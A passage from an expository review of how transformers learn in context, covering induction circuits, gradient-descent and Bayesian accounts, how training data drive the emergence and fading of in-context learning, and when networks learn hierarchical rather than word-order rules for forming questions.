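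Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether a model has to learn to copy first by discouraging copying during training. They trained a one-billion-parameter model and left out of its loss every token that completed a pair already present in the same text, which was 31.7 per cent of all tokens. After 5,000 steps the model repeated random sequences with 13.3 per cent accuracy, against 93.7 per cent for a normally trained model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random barely changed accuracy (93.5 per cent), so the drop depended on which tokens were left out.

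On 34 few-shot tasks that require new answers, the two models scored almost the same, with 19.5 per cent for the altered model and 20.6 for the normal one. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such cases, the altered model scored 22.1 per cent and the normal one 15.1. Both models also began to improve at about the same point in training. A model therefore does not need a full set of induction heads to infer a task. However, some weak induction heads did form in the altered model, and neither model was good at these tasks, so a small amount of copying may still help start the process.

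More recent causal evidence also favours a compact code. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama-3-8B prompts that illustrated a factual relation, along with corrupted versions that didn't. They patched part of the residual stream from the intact run into the corrupted one. A subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, restored 78.8 per cent of the lost accuracy, and patching all the other dimensions restored none. Inserting the code for a different relation moved the answers towards that relation. The patch only shows where the information about the relation sits, so Tang and colleagues don't claim that the whole computation is this small. The model could also be expected to know the relations already, so this is again evidence about recognising.

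### A step of gradient descent inside the network

In principle, attention can also fit a new function to the examples. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that simplified transformers trained on regression problems can do this by a form of gradient descent. The weights stay fixed, but the activations go through the same arithmetic as they would if the weights had changed.

Suppose the prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, and the aim is to find $w$ such that $w \cdot x_i$ is close to $y_i$. The usual loss and its gradient are

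$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

Starting from $w = 0$, the gradient is $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. Gradient descent subtracts $\eta$ times the gradient, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so one step leads to $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. For a new input $x_q$ the prediction is then

$$\hat{y} = w_1\cdot x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

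An attention head can compute this sum. In linear attention, a simplified form that skips the usual normalisation of the weights, a head's output is $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q)$, where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of example $i$ and $q$ is the query. If the key is $x_i$, the query is $x_q$ and the value is $\frac{\eta}{N}y_i$, this output equals the prediction above.

For the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ with $\eta = 0.4$, the sum of $y_i x_i$ is $2 + 8 = 10$, so the learned slope is $\frac{0.4}{2}\times 10 = 2$. For the input 3, the first example contributes $0.2\times 2\times 3 = 1.2$ and the second contributes $0.2\times 4\times 6 = 4.8$. Their sum is 6, which equals the learned slope times the input.

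This result depends on the learning rate, $\eta = 0.4$. With the examples $(1,2)$ and $(3,6)$, which lie on the same line, the same step gives a slope of 4 instead of 2. A single step from zero finds the right slope only if $\eta$ times the average of $x_i^2$ equals 1, so outer learning would have to tune $\eta$ to the inputs that are typical in training. More layers could take more steps, making the result less sensitive to $\eta$.

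Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, wrote down by hand a set of weights that make a linear-attention layer take one such step. This proves that the architecture has the capacity to do it. They also proved something much more general about the MLP that follows an attention layer. Let $W$ be its first weight matrix, $A(x)$ the attention output for a token without the context, and $\delta A$ the change that the context makes to that output. Processing the prompt then has the same effect as removing the context and changing $W$ by

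$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\,\delta A)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\|A(x)\|^{2}}$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$ gives $W\,\delta A$, the context's contribution. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to deeper layers and more realistic components, and checked it on small regression problems.

The equation holds for any prompt, even one without a task in it, and for a network with random weights, so it doesn't prove that a prompt trains the model. The network also never computes $\Delta W$. Dherin and colleagues add that one can rewrite any sequence of weight changes as gradient descent by choosing a suitable loss for each step. A loss that stays the same from step to step and measures success at the task would count as evidence of training. They derive one for linear attention, and for ordinary attention they offer experiments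 on linear functions.

The case is even weaker for real language models. Deutch and colleagues argued in 2024 that showing what a transformer can express doesn't show what training on text produces, and suggested that the statistics of the training data are a better place to look for an explanation.

Gradient descent looks unlikely as a general account of few-shot prompting. In a 2022 experiment, Min and colleagues replaced the labels in few-shot classification prompts with random ones, and accuracy fell only slightly. Every term in the formula above contains a label $y_i$, so if the labels are $+1$ and $-1$ at random, the terms tend to cancel and the prediction should be close to useless. A model that starts from good values of $w$ instead of zero would lose less accuracy, but then most of its skill comes from the starting point, and it learns little from the examples. A model could still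 do something like regression when a prompt really does consist of numbers.

### Bayesian inference over tasks

Bayes' rule, which gave the ideal prediction for the coins, can also rank tasks. Suppose a model's training text came from a mixture of tasks $t$ with prior probabilities $P(t)$. Given the examples $D$ in a prompt, the ideal predictor weights each task by how well it explains them and averages the tasks' answers:

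$$P(t\mid D)\ \propto\ P(t)\prod_{i}P(y_i\mid x_i,t), \qquad P(y\mid x_q,D)=\sum_{t}P(t\mid D)\,P(y\mid x_q,t)$$

If the only possible tasks are "double it", "add one" and "square it", all equally likely, then the example $(1,2)$ rules out squaring, and the predictor gives 6 and 4 a probability of one half each for the input 3. The example $(2,4)$ then rules out adding one, which leaves 6. The gradient step also arrived at 6, by fitting a slope that could have taken any value, so we can't tell from the answer alone which method a model used.

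Sometimes the two accounts coincide. Tang and colleagues point out that for linear tasks with normally distributed slopes and noise, the Bayesian prediction is the same as that of ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line that penalises large slopes. So a transformer whose answers match Bayes' rule may have computed them by any procedure that gives the same result.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, find a place for both recognising and learning. In their theory, nature first draws a type of task, such as linear functions, and then a particular function of that type. They split a model's average error into two parts:

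$$\text{error} = \text{Bayes gap} + \text{posterior variance}$$

The Bayes gap is the difference between the model's predictions and the ideal ones, and it shrinks with more pretraining. The posterior variance is the error that even an ideal predictor makes because the examples don't fully determine the function. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that uncertainty about the type of task falls exponentially toward zero as the number of examples grows. If each example is ten times as probable under the correct type as under its rival, three examples make the odds a thousand to one. The remaining error comes from estimating the particular function, which usually takes more examples. The first few examples might show that the task is linear, for instance, while the slope is still uncertain.

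Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, argue more firmly for recognition. They prove that a model can pick up a task efficiently from a prompt if its pretraining data is a mixture of tasks, and conclude that in this setting the model mainly identifies the task. That conclusion depends heavily on the setting, because a model that was trained on every task mostly just has to identify the right one.

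These theories explain what a well-trained predictor should do, but they assume much of what we would like to know about real models. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) assumes that idealised pretraining produces the Bayesian predictor. Wakayama and Suzuki analyse a transformer that gives every example equal attention, which suits examples in random order but rules out induction heads. The theory also predicts that a model will do worse as the inputs in a prompt become less like those in pretraining, and the experiments below partly support this.

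### A circuit that infers the task

An experiment on a small network shows how training could take a model from memorising answers to inferring tasks. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two attention layers on a problem that it couldn't solve by copying. The problem had 64 classes of items, 32 labels and three tasks, each of which assigned labels to the classes differently. Each prompt contained four items labelled according to one task, followed by a fifth item without a label. To label the fifth item, the network had to work out which of the three tasks applied.

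Accuracy plateaued three times. At the first plateau, between 30 and 40 per cent, both layers attended only to the fifth item. The network had memorised the possible labels for each item but ignored the examples, so it was guessing among three tasks. At the second, about 75 per cent, the first layer also attended to the labels in the prompt but did not match them to their items. At the third, 100 per cent, the first layer joined each example's item to its label, and the second layer read the joined pairs.

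It may seem odd that labels without their items are of any use. Minegishi and colleagues worked out why in a simpler version with two tasks, in which no two classes share a label. Suppose the fifth item has label A under one task and B under the other. If B appears among the examples, some other item has that label under the current task, so the answer must be A. With $K$ classes and four examples, the chance that the prompt gives away the answer like this is $4/(K-1)$, and otherwise the network has to guess between two labels. Expected accuracy is therefore

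$$\frac{4}{K-1} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{4}{K-1}\right)$$

which is 79 per cent for 8 classes and 56 per cent for 32. Networks that the researchers had restricted to this circuit matched the prediction closely.

Shuffling the labels among the items doesn't affect a circuit that uses only the labels. Minegishi and colleagues found that accuracy on prompts with shuffled labels rose as the model reached the second plateau. They propose that similar circuits explain why large models cope with random labels in the experiment by Min and colleagues. This is plausible, since a list such as "positive, negative, positive" shows that the task is to judge sentiment. In a limited check on a real language model, GPT2-XL, they gave it film reviews to classify and found that labels attended to their reviews mostly in early layers, while the final token attended to the labels in later ones. They expected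 this order from the finished circuit, but they didn't remove any attention heads to test whether the pattern affects the model's answers.

The finished circuit first joins each item to what follows it, as an induction circuit does. Gradient descent on text would also need this step, because $x_i$ and $y_i$ arrive as separate tokens, so several of the proposed mechanisms may share an early component. However, even the finished circuit only recognises tasks. It chooses among three that training had stored in the weights, and the experiment didn't test the network on a fourth.

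### Recognising a task or learning a new one

To test learning, a prompt must contain something that the training text can't have supplied. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, built prompts from randomly chosen tokens and gave them to the Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and to several Llama models. In one task the model had to continue a random sequence that had appeared earlier. In another, a particular token in each example determined an arbitrary label, sometimes with distracting tokens around it. A third asked for the token at a fixed position in a list of four. The largest Pythia model did very well on the easy versions and poorly on some of the others:

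| Task for Pythia-12B | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated sequence of ten tokens | 99.9% (exact repetition) | 70.7% (ten different random tokens inserted each time) |
| Give the label that goes with a token | 99.4% (no distractors) | 66.9% (ten distractors) |
| Pick a token from a list of four | 90.1% (the last) | 22.4% (the second) |

The near-perfect scores can't come from remembering the answers, so the model learned something from the prompt. But it learned new content for a familiar operation. To continue a sequence or find a token's label, the model can look up an earlier occurrence and copy what came after it, as induction heads do. Picking the second of four tokens is just as simple a rule, but the model did about as well on it as random guessing would.

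Niu and colleagues also found that copying accuracy depends on which tokens the sequence contains. They used a token's number in the model's vocabulary as a rough guide to how common it is, since common tokens tend to have lower numbers. Accuracy was lower for rarer tokens, with a correlation of $-0.76$ in the largest model. They then tested checkpoints from different points in training to see whether more training would remove the effect. Copying appeared between steps 512 and 1,000, first for common tokens. The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens then narrowed until about step 20,000 and stayed roughly constant after that. The gap was similar in all the models large enough to do the task.

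This contradicts Olsson and colleagues' statement that the induction rule applies regardless of what A and B are. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm, but ruling out a symbolic algorithm seems too strong. A head finds a match by comparing vectors, and training has had fewer chances to refine the vectors of rare tokens, so the head could apply the same rule everywhere and still miss more matches among rare tokens. Settling this would require examining the heads while they fail.

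By contrast, the ability to translate common words from a few examples improved gradually over training and with model size. This task relies on vocabulary the model must already have, so it too mostly tests recognition. In the hardest task, the prompt swapped the capitals of two countries and gave the new capital of one, and the model had to name the new capital of the other. This requires using stored facts while overriding one of them, and accuracy fluctuated a lot from one checkpoint to the next.

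de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, takes up the question of whether any of this deserves the name. In learning theory, a learner has learned a task if it probably makes few errors on new cases, including cases from a different distribution than the examples. Nothing in this definition requires the learner to change its weights, so in-context learning can qualify. Whether it does is then an empirical matter, and the change of distribution is the demanding part.

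De Wynter tested four models, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, on nine tasks with artificial alphabets. The tasks included judging whether a string contains an even number of zeros and whether a series of moves leads out of a maze. Average accuracy was highest with 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful that people usually put in a prompt. With that many examples, replacing the instructions with random words made little or no difference, so the models must have relied on the examples. The positions and proportions of the labels also stopped mattering much.

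The models' accuracy fell as the distribution of the test cases moved further from that of the examples, especially when prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy differed by as much as 31 per cent between closely related tasks, and simple methods such as decision trees did better than the models' average on half of the tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning, though not a robust kind, and suggests that models pick up statistical regularities of the prompt more than the relations that define the task.

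The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and de Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the accuracy figures don't apply to current systems. The design also can't fully separate learning a task from recognising it. Checking for an even number of zeros is a standard computer science exercise, and a model that has read about it may need the examples only to identify it. Researchers can remove familiar content by using random tokens, as Niu and colleagues did, and familiar wording by using an artificial alphabet, but it is much harder to find a rule that is easy to check, short enough to show in a prompt, and absent from everything people have written.

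## Which training data make in-context learning appear, last or fade?

When researchers train a small network on data they generate, they know which tasks it has seen, so they can tell whether it is learning a new task or recognising an old one. These experiments show that the same transformer may memorise its training tasks or learn new ones from the prompt, depending on the data and how long training lasts. Some networks learn in context for a while, then lose the ability as training continues.

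### Bursts and rare classes

The idea that the data are responsible for in-context learning goes back to Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They started from how text differs from the evenly mixed data of ordinary image classification. Words come in bursts, so a character's surname appears many times in one novel but is absent from most other texts. Most words are rare, and many change meaning between texts.

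To test these properties separately, Chan and colleagues used Omniglot, which contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. They trained a transformer on sequences of eight labeled images followed by a ninth image to label. In a bursty sequence, the ninth image's character also appeared three times among the first eight. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorize the label or copy it from the context.

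Two tests distinguished these strategies. The test of in-context learning used new characters and reassigned the labels 0 and 1 in each sequence, so stored labels were useless. The test of in-weight learning used familiar characters but left the ninth image's character out of the context.

A larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weight learning. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. In-context learning also improved when a character's label could change between sequences, and when the drawings of a character varied more. The extra variation made both kinds of learning harder, especially in-weight learning.

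When all characters were equally common, no network did well on both tests. Chan and colleagues then made the frequency of the $x$-th most common character proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, which is close to the value for words in natural languages, the network memorised the common characters and still learned new ones from context. Recurrent networks trained on bursty data never did better than chance on the in-context test. The recurrent networks of 2001 did learn new functions, but their training data used a different function in every sequence, so they had no fixed answers to memorise.

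### How many tasks are enough?

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how many different tasks a transformer must see in training for in-context learning to emerge. Each task was a list of eight numbers, $w$, and each prompt gave up to 16 examples of inputs $x$ with answers $y = w\cdot x$ plus noise. They drew $K$ such lists at random before training and trained the model only on those.

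They compared the network with two ideal predictors. A memorising predictor applies Bayes' rule to the $K$ stored lists and averages them, weighting each by how well it fits the prompt. The other, ridge regression, allows for every possible list. The memorising predictor has a lower loss than ridge regression on the training tasks but a higher loss on new ones.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it came closer to ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more sequences from the same tasks harmed in-context learning by pushing the network towards memorising. Above the threshold, it made the network more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have lowered the training loss.

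The threshold also depends on the network and how it is trained. It was only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks for a smaller transformer. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, also lowered the threshold. These results show that a threshold exists, but they don't explain what determines it.

### Four ways to continue a sequence

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in a setting where they could trace the circuits. They randomly drew $K$ Markov chains over ten states, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. They then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from those chains.

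As a smaller example, suppose the network has stored two chains with states A and B, and both chains are equally likely before the network sees the sequence. In both, A and B are equally likely to follow B. B follows A with probability 0.9 in chain 1 and 0.3 in chain 2. The sequence so far is A B B A B A.

One strategy is to count transitions and ignore the stored chains. Both earlier As were followed by B, so the rule from the coin example (add one to the count and two to the total) gives B a probability of $(2+1)/(2+2) = 0.75$.

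Another strategy is to work out which stored chain produced the sequence. Two steps from A to B are $(0.9/0.3)^2 = 9$ times as probable under chain 1, and the steps from B don't favour either chain. Chain 1 therefore has a probability of 0.9, and the prediction for B is

$$0.9\times 0.9 + 0.1\times 0.3 = 0.84$$

Each strategy also has a cruder version that uses only how often each state occurs. A and B occur three times each, so their counts give almost no information about the chain.

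| Strategy | Evidence from the sequence | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Generalise | State frequencies | 0.50 |
| Generalise | Transitions | 0.75 |
| Memorise | State frequencies | 0.59 |
| Memorise | Transitions | 0.84 |

If the sequence comes from chain 1, the memorising strategy is closer to the true value of 0.9 than the estimate from transition counts after very little evidence. But if it comes from a new chain in which B follows A half the time, the estimate from counts approaches 0.5 as the sequence gets longer, while the memorising strategy settles on chain 2 and keeps predicting 0.3.

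### A circuit for each strategy

Gibson and colleagues found the circuits by ablating one connection at a time. When the network generalises from state frequencies, its first attention layer averages over the whole sequence and the first MLP turns that average into a prediction. The cruder memorising circuit computes the same average, but its MLPs combine it with the current state to retrieve stored transition probabilities.

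The network generalises from transitions using an induction circuit that averages over all matches instead of copying one. In the example, it would find the two earlier As and read the B after each.

The circuit that memorises from transitions also begins by joining each state to the one before it. The first MLP then turns each pair into a code $\lambda$, the second attention layer averages these codes over the sequence, and the second MLP uses the average and the current state $s_n$ to make the prediction $\hat{\pi}_n$:

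$$\varphi_n = \frac{\lambda(s_0, s_1) + \lambda(s_1, s_2) + \cdots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}, \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

Here $\psi$ is the second MLP's computation. The average $\varphi_n$ is a task vector, similar to the function vectors in language models. When the researchers patched the task vector from one chain's sequence into another's, the network predicted according to the first chain's transitions.

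However, a network can use a task vector without memorising its training chains. In a simplified version of this circuit, a task vector with enough dimensions could encode the transition frequencies themselves. After training on enough chains, this simplified network predicted new chains almost optimally without any induction head.

### Two thresholds

All the networks began by using state frequencies. What they did next depended on the number of chains:

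| Number of chains, $K$ | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | The network memorises and never forms an induction circuit |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It generalises to new chains for a while, then memorises |
| Above about 7,000 | It keeps generalising |

Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold as a race between memorising the chains and forming an induction circuit. The induction circuit takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorising takes longer when there are more. The circuit that predicts better early on gains more influence over the output and so receives a larger share of the later weight changes, which slows the other circuit's learning. They trained 64 networks with 94 chains, varying only the random seed. Some formed the induction circuit early, and the rest had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

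Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit without changing the architecture roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second MLP the identity of the current chain sped up memorisation and raised the threshold about tenfold.

They attribute the upper threshold to limited capacity, since the network has to store and retrieve every chain it memorises. The evidence is less direct, because no experiment can show that a network will never memorise. The researchers found that the time for which generalisation lasted grew roughly as $(7000-K)^{-2}$, so halving $K$'s distance from 7,000 made generalisation last about four times as long. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains that the networks memorised, put the limit near 5,000. In the simplified circuit, the limit depended mostly on the size of the task vector and on the MLP that decodes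 it. Removing one of that MLP's hidden layers lowered the limit tenfold.

### Why in-context learning fades

The result in the middle range resembles an earlier finding. Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps, but Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning peaked and then faded while the training loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the fading.

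More characters slowed the decline, and a moderately uneven frequency distribution delayed it. With an exponent of 2, in-context learning never appeared. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, seemed to stop the fading within the training time tested, but the networks then memorised little or nothing.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that the strategy that replaced in-context learning in their two-layer transformers still relied partly on the prompt. The network used its stored knowledge to choose among the labels in the prompt. The correct label had to be there, but it could be next to the wrong image.

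This hybrid strategy and in-context learning share the second attention layer, which finds a label and copies it to the output. They compete for the first layer, where in-context learning needs heads that attend to the previous token, to join each image to its label, and the hybrid needs heads that attend to their own position. When the researchers replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training, the networks behaved almost as before, so the switch between strategies must happen mainly in the first layer.

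The sharing also helps in-context learning appear. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a network trained from scratch made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had already acquired the hybrid. But when they started from a network in which the hybrid was fully formed, in-context learning never appeared, even on bursty data. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory.

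The explanation also suggested a way to make in-context learning last. Normally the network has to match two different drawings of a character, which puts in-context learning at a slight disadvantage once the hybrid has formed. When the context contained exactly the same drawing as the final image, in-context learning lasted in both the small networks and 12-layer ones.

### Loss against complexity

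Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the whole pattern without reference to circuits. They borrow rational analysis from cognitive science, which explains behaviour as the best response to the data under given limits. Their formula treats a network's prediction as a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising predictor. After $N$ training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

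$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta C$$

$\Delta L$ is how much memorising lowers the loss on the training tasks, and $\Delta C$ is the penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers estimate complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data, so storing more tasks increases the penalty. They fit three parameters, $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and an exponent in $\Delta C$, to the networks' behaviour.

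Early in training $N$ is small, the penalty dominates, and the simpler generalising predictor has more weight. The loss term grows with training, and memorising takes over when $\eta$ reaches zero, at

$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the ratio of $\Delta C$ to $\Delta L$ would quadruple the time until in-context learning fades. Extra tasks raise the penalty and can also shrink the advantage of memorising. The formula therefore predicts that this time grows faster than the number of tasks, and experiments confirmed this. In linear regression, it accounted for an average of 97 per cent of the variance in the networks' predictions.

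Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the word "non-Bayesian" in the title of the regression study. Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer if any task could occur, but not if the only possible tasks are those in the training set.

The studies disagree more substantially about very long training. Raventós and colleagues found that networks above their threshold only moved closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on a task about drawing balls from urns and saw a slow drift towards memorising, even with many tasks. Both groups could be right about their own task, and a capacity limit like the one Gibson and colleagues propose would eventually stop the drift.

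The formula describes the results well, but loss and complexity don't seem to be the full cause. Slowing one circuit's learning moved the lower threshold for Markov chains, although it changed neither the data nor the complexity of either strategy. The formula could account for this shift only with different fitted numbers. It also gives the same prediction for every random seed, whereas networks trained on 94 chains had one of two outcomes, depending on the seed.

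### From artificial data to language models

None of the numerical thresholds carries over directly to language models. A text corpus has no list of separate tasks to count, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge. The regression studies also draw the examples in a prompt independently, while neighbouring passages of text are related. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, worked out what this does in a simplified transformer with linear attention. If the examples are correlated with one another but not with the final question, a prompt of $\ell$ examples is worth only

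$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k+\rho}\,\ell$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the amount of noise and $k$ measures the correlation, starting from 1 for none. Without noise and with $k = 2$, 32 examples are worth 16. Correlation between the examples and the final question has the opposite effect and reduces the error, especially with the ordinary attention that language models use.

Findings about size are also hard to apply to other networks, because the effect depends on which part of the network grows. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks with wider MLPs memorised more, but in the 2023 experiments a wider residual stream slowed the fading of in-context learning. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* that 12 layers favoured in-context learning more than 4 did, whereas a larger image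 encoder nearly eliminated it. They also built a network that processes the context and the final item separately, and it did well at both in-context and in-weight learning on artificial tasks. The conflict between the two may therefore come partly from the standard transformer's design.

Strategies do seem to compete in large models, though the competition looks different there. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) followed OLMo 3 and Apertus, two families of language models with public training data and checkpoints. One test showed a model several sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer was 8. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model was right 81 per cent of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion, and 82 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

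Similar swings occurred when the examples reversed familiar labels, such as by calling good film reviews negative. Larger models followed the examples more often but still had sudden lapses on harder tasks. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determines which prevail. This is plausible but unproven. The training data were randomly shuffled, so neighbouring stretches differed only by chance, and those differences would matter only if the circuits were very evenly matched. The swings also reverse within billions of tokens, unlike the lasting decline in the small networks.

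Experiments that change a language model's training data give more direct evidence. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that define endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The prompt shows a "big one" word ending in "-or-um" and asks for a "big many" word. A model that combines the definitions answers "-or-nak", while one that copies the nearest example answers "-or-um". Size did not determine the outcome among the 17 models. Pythia-12B copied the example, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the definitions.

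The researchers then continued training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, SmolLM2, on different kinds of text. Training on a billion tokens that included natural passages defining a term and later using it made no difference. The model learned to combine word endings from artificial documents that contained definitions of endings followed by questions about them. Exercises rewritten from real documents made the model better at following new meanings for labels but did not change its performance on the word endings.

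## When do networks learn hierarchical structure instead of surface order?

The training data also affect which kind of grammatical rule a network learns. Researchers have trained many small networks on sentences that fit both a rule about word order and a rule about nested structure, then tested them on sentences where the two rules disagree. Which rule a network follows depends on the mix of training sentences, how long training lasts and which words count towards the loss, though sometimes networks that differ only in their random seed follow different rules.

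### Two rules for forming a question

To turn an English statement into a yes-or-no question, a speaker moves an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network could get this right by moving the first auxiliary in the sentence or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause, since both are "does". The two rules disagree about this sentence:

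> My unicorn who doesn't sing does move.

The first auxiliary, "doesn't", belongs to a clause inside the subject. Moving it produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while moving the main auxiliary, "does", produces the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" To find the main auxiliary in general, a network needs something like the sentence's syntax tree, which groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Moving the main auxiliary is therefore called the tree rule, and moving the first auxiliary is called the order rule.

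Linguists have argued about such pairs of rules for decades. Noam Chomsky held that children hear too little evidence to learn grammar from examples alone, so part of it must be innate. In 2018, McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained neural networks to turn statements into questions, using only examples on which the two rules agree. They then tested the networks on 10,000 statements on which the rules disagree. The score is the percentage of questions that begin with the right word, so a network that follows the order rule scores 0 and one that follows the tree rule scores 100.

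In half of the 100,000 training examples, the task is to copy a statement instead of turning it into a question. Some of these statements have the same structure as the unicorn sentence, so the structure appears in training, but never as a question.

McCoy and colleagues also made a task in which the network changes sentences such as "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" to the present tense. The tree rule makes the verb agree with its subject, while the order rule makes it agree with the nearest noun. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same design for passive sentences, where the tree rule moves the object to the front and the order rule moves the second noun there.

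In early studies, networks tended to learn the order rule. Ordinary recurrent networks mostly failed the test, while networks that received the correct syntax tree as part of their input passed. Studies in 2021 and 2022 found that transformers failed too.

### Longer training and a different loss

The transformers in those studies may have failed because training ended too early. Researchers usually stop when accuracy on held-out familiar sentences no longer improves. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained for 300,000 steps, with ten random seeds for each network size. At the usual stopping point, average accuracy on the unfamiliar sentences was below 50 per cent in both the question task and the tense task. By the end it was about 80 per cent, and several seeds were nearly perfect.

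They call this late switch "structural grokking". "Grokking" was already the term for when a network trained on simple arithmetic begins to generalise long after memorising its examples.

Murty and colleagues tested networks with 2 to 10 layers, and those of intermediate depth switched to the tree rule most often. They also measured how closely a network's computation resembles one that builds a sentence phrase by phrase, and networks of the most successful depth scored highest. However, the trees that best described the computation grew closer to the correct syntax in all the networks, even those that kept moving the wrong auxiliary. Evidently, a network can compute in a way that resembles the syntax tree without using the tree to choose which auxiliary to move.

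The loss matters as well. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, noticed that the transformers that had failed learned only to produce the answer, whereas those of Murty and colleagues were language models that learned to predict the statement too. The unicorn example with the waiting dogs has 21 tokens, of which the first 11 are the statement and an instruction to form a question. The two losses are

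$$L_{\text{all}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{21}\log p(s_i\mid s_1,\ldots,s_{i-1}), \qquad L_{\text{answer}} = -\sum_{i=12}^{21}\log p(s_i\mid s_1,\ldots,s_{i-1})$$

Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, including German questions and passive sentences. Only language modelling, which uses $L_{\text{all}}$, did well on every task. It averaged roughly 75 per cent on English questions, with some seeds reaching 100. A small recurrent network also learned the tree rule, but only when trained as a language model, so architecture can't fully explain the early failures. The objective doesn't fully determine the outcome either, since a 12-layer language model with the loss restricted to the answer still learned the tree rule for English questions in three of five seeds.

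Ahuja and colleagues suggest that networks learn the tree rule because it is part of a simpler description of the whole dataset. The order rule is simpler for moving an auxiliary alone, but a language model has to predict every word, and a grammar with nested phrases can describe a noun phrase once and use it anywhere. The researchers wrote nested and flat grammars for subject-verb agreement and scored each on simplicity and fit to the training sentences. Transformers tended to learn the tree rule when a nested grammar scored higher. In one case a flat grammar scored higher, and the transformers did not learn the tree rule.

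### Both rules in one network

A network that learns the tree rule doesn't necessarily lose the order rule. Ahuja and colleagues took a language model after 15,000 training steps, when it got 30 per cent of the unfamiliar questions right, and searched for sets of attention heads that would do better or worse by themselves. They switched heads off without changing the weights. One set scored 100 per cent on the unfamiliar questions. Another scored 0 per cent on them but still got the familiar ones right, as the order rule would predict.

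Heads that follow the order rule could be found from about step 6,000 and heads that follow the tree rule from about step 9,000, when the whole network still got only 5 per cent right. Both sets remained for most of the rest of training, although the network as a whole moved towards the tree rule.

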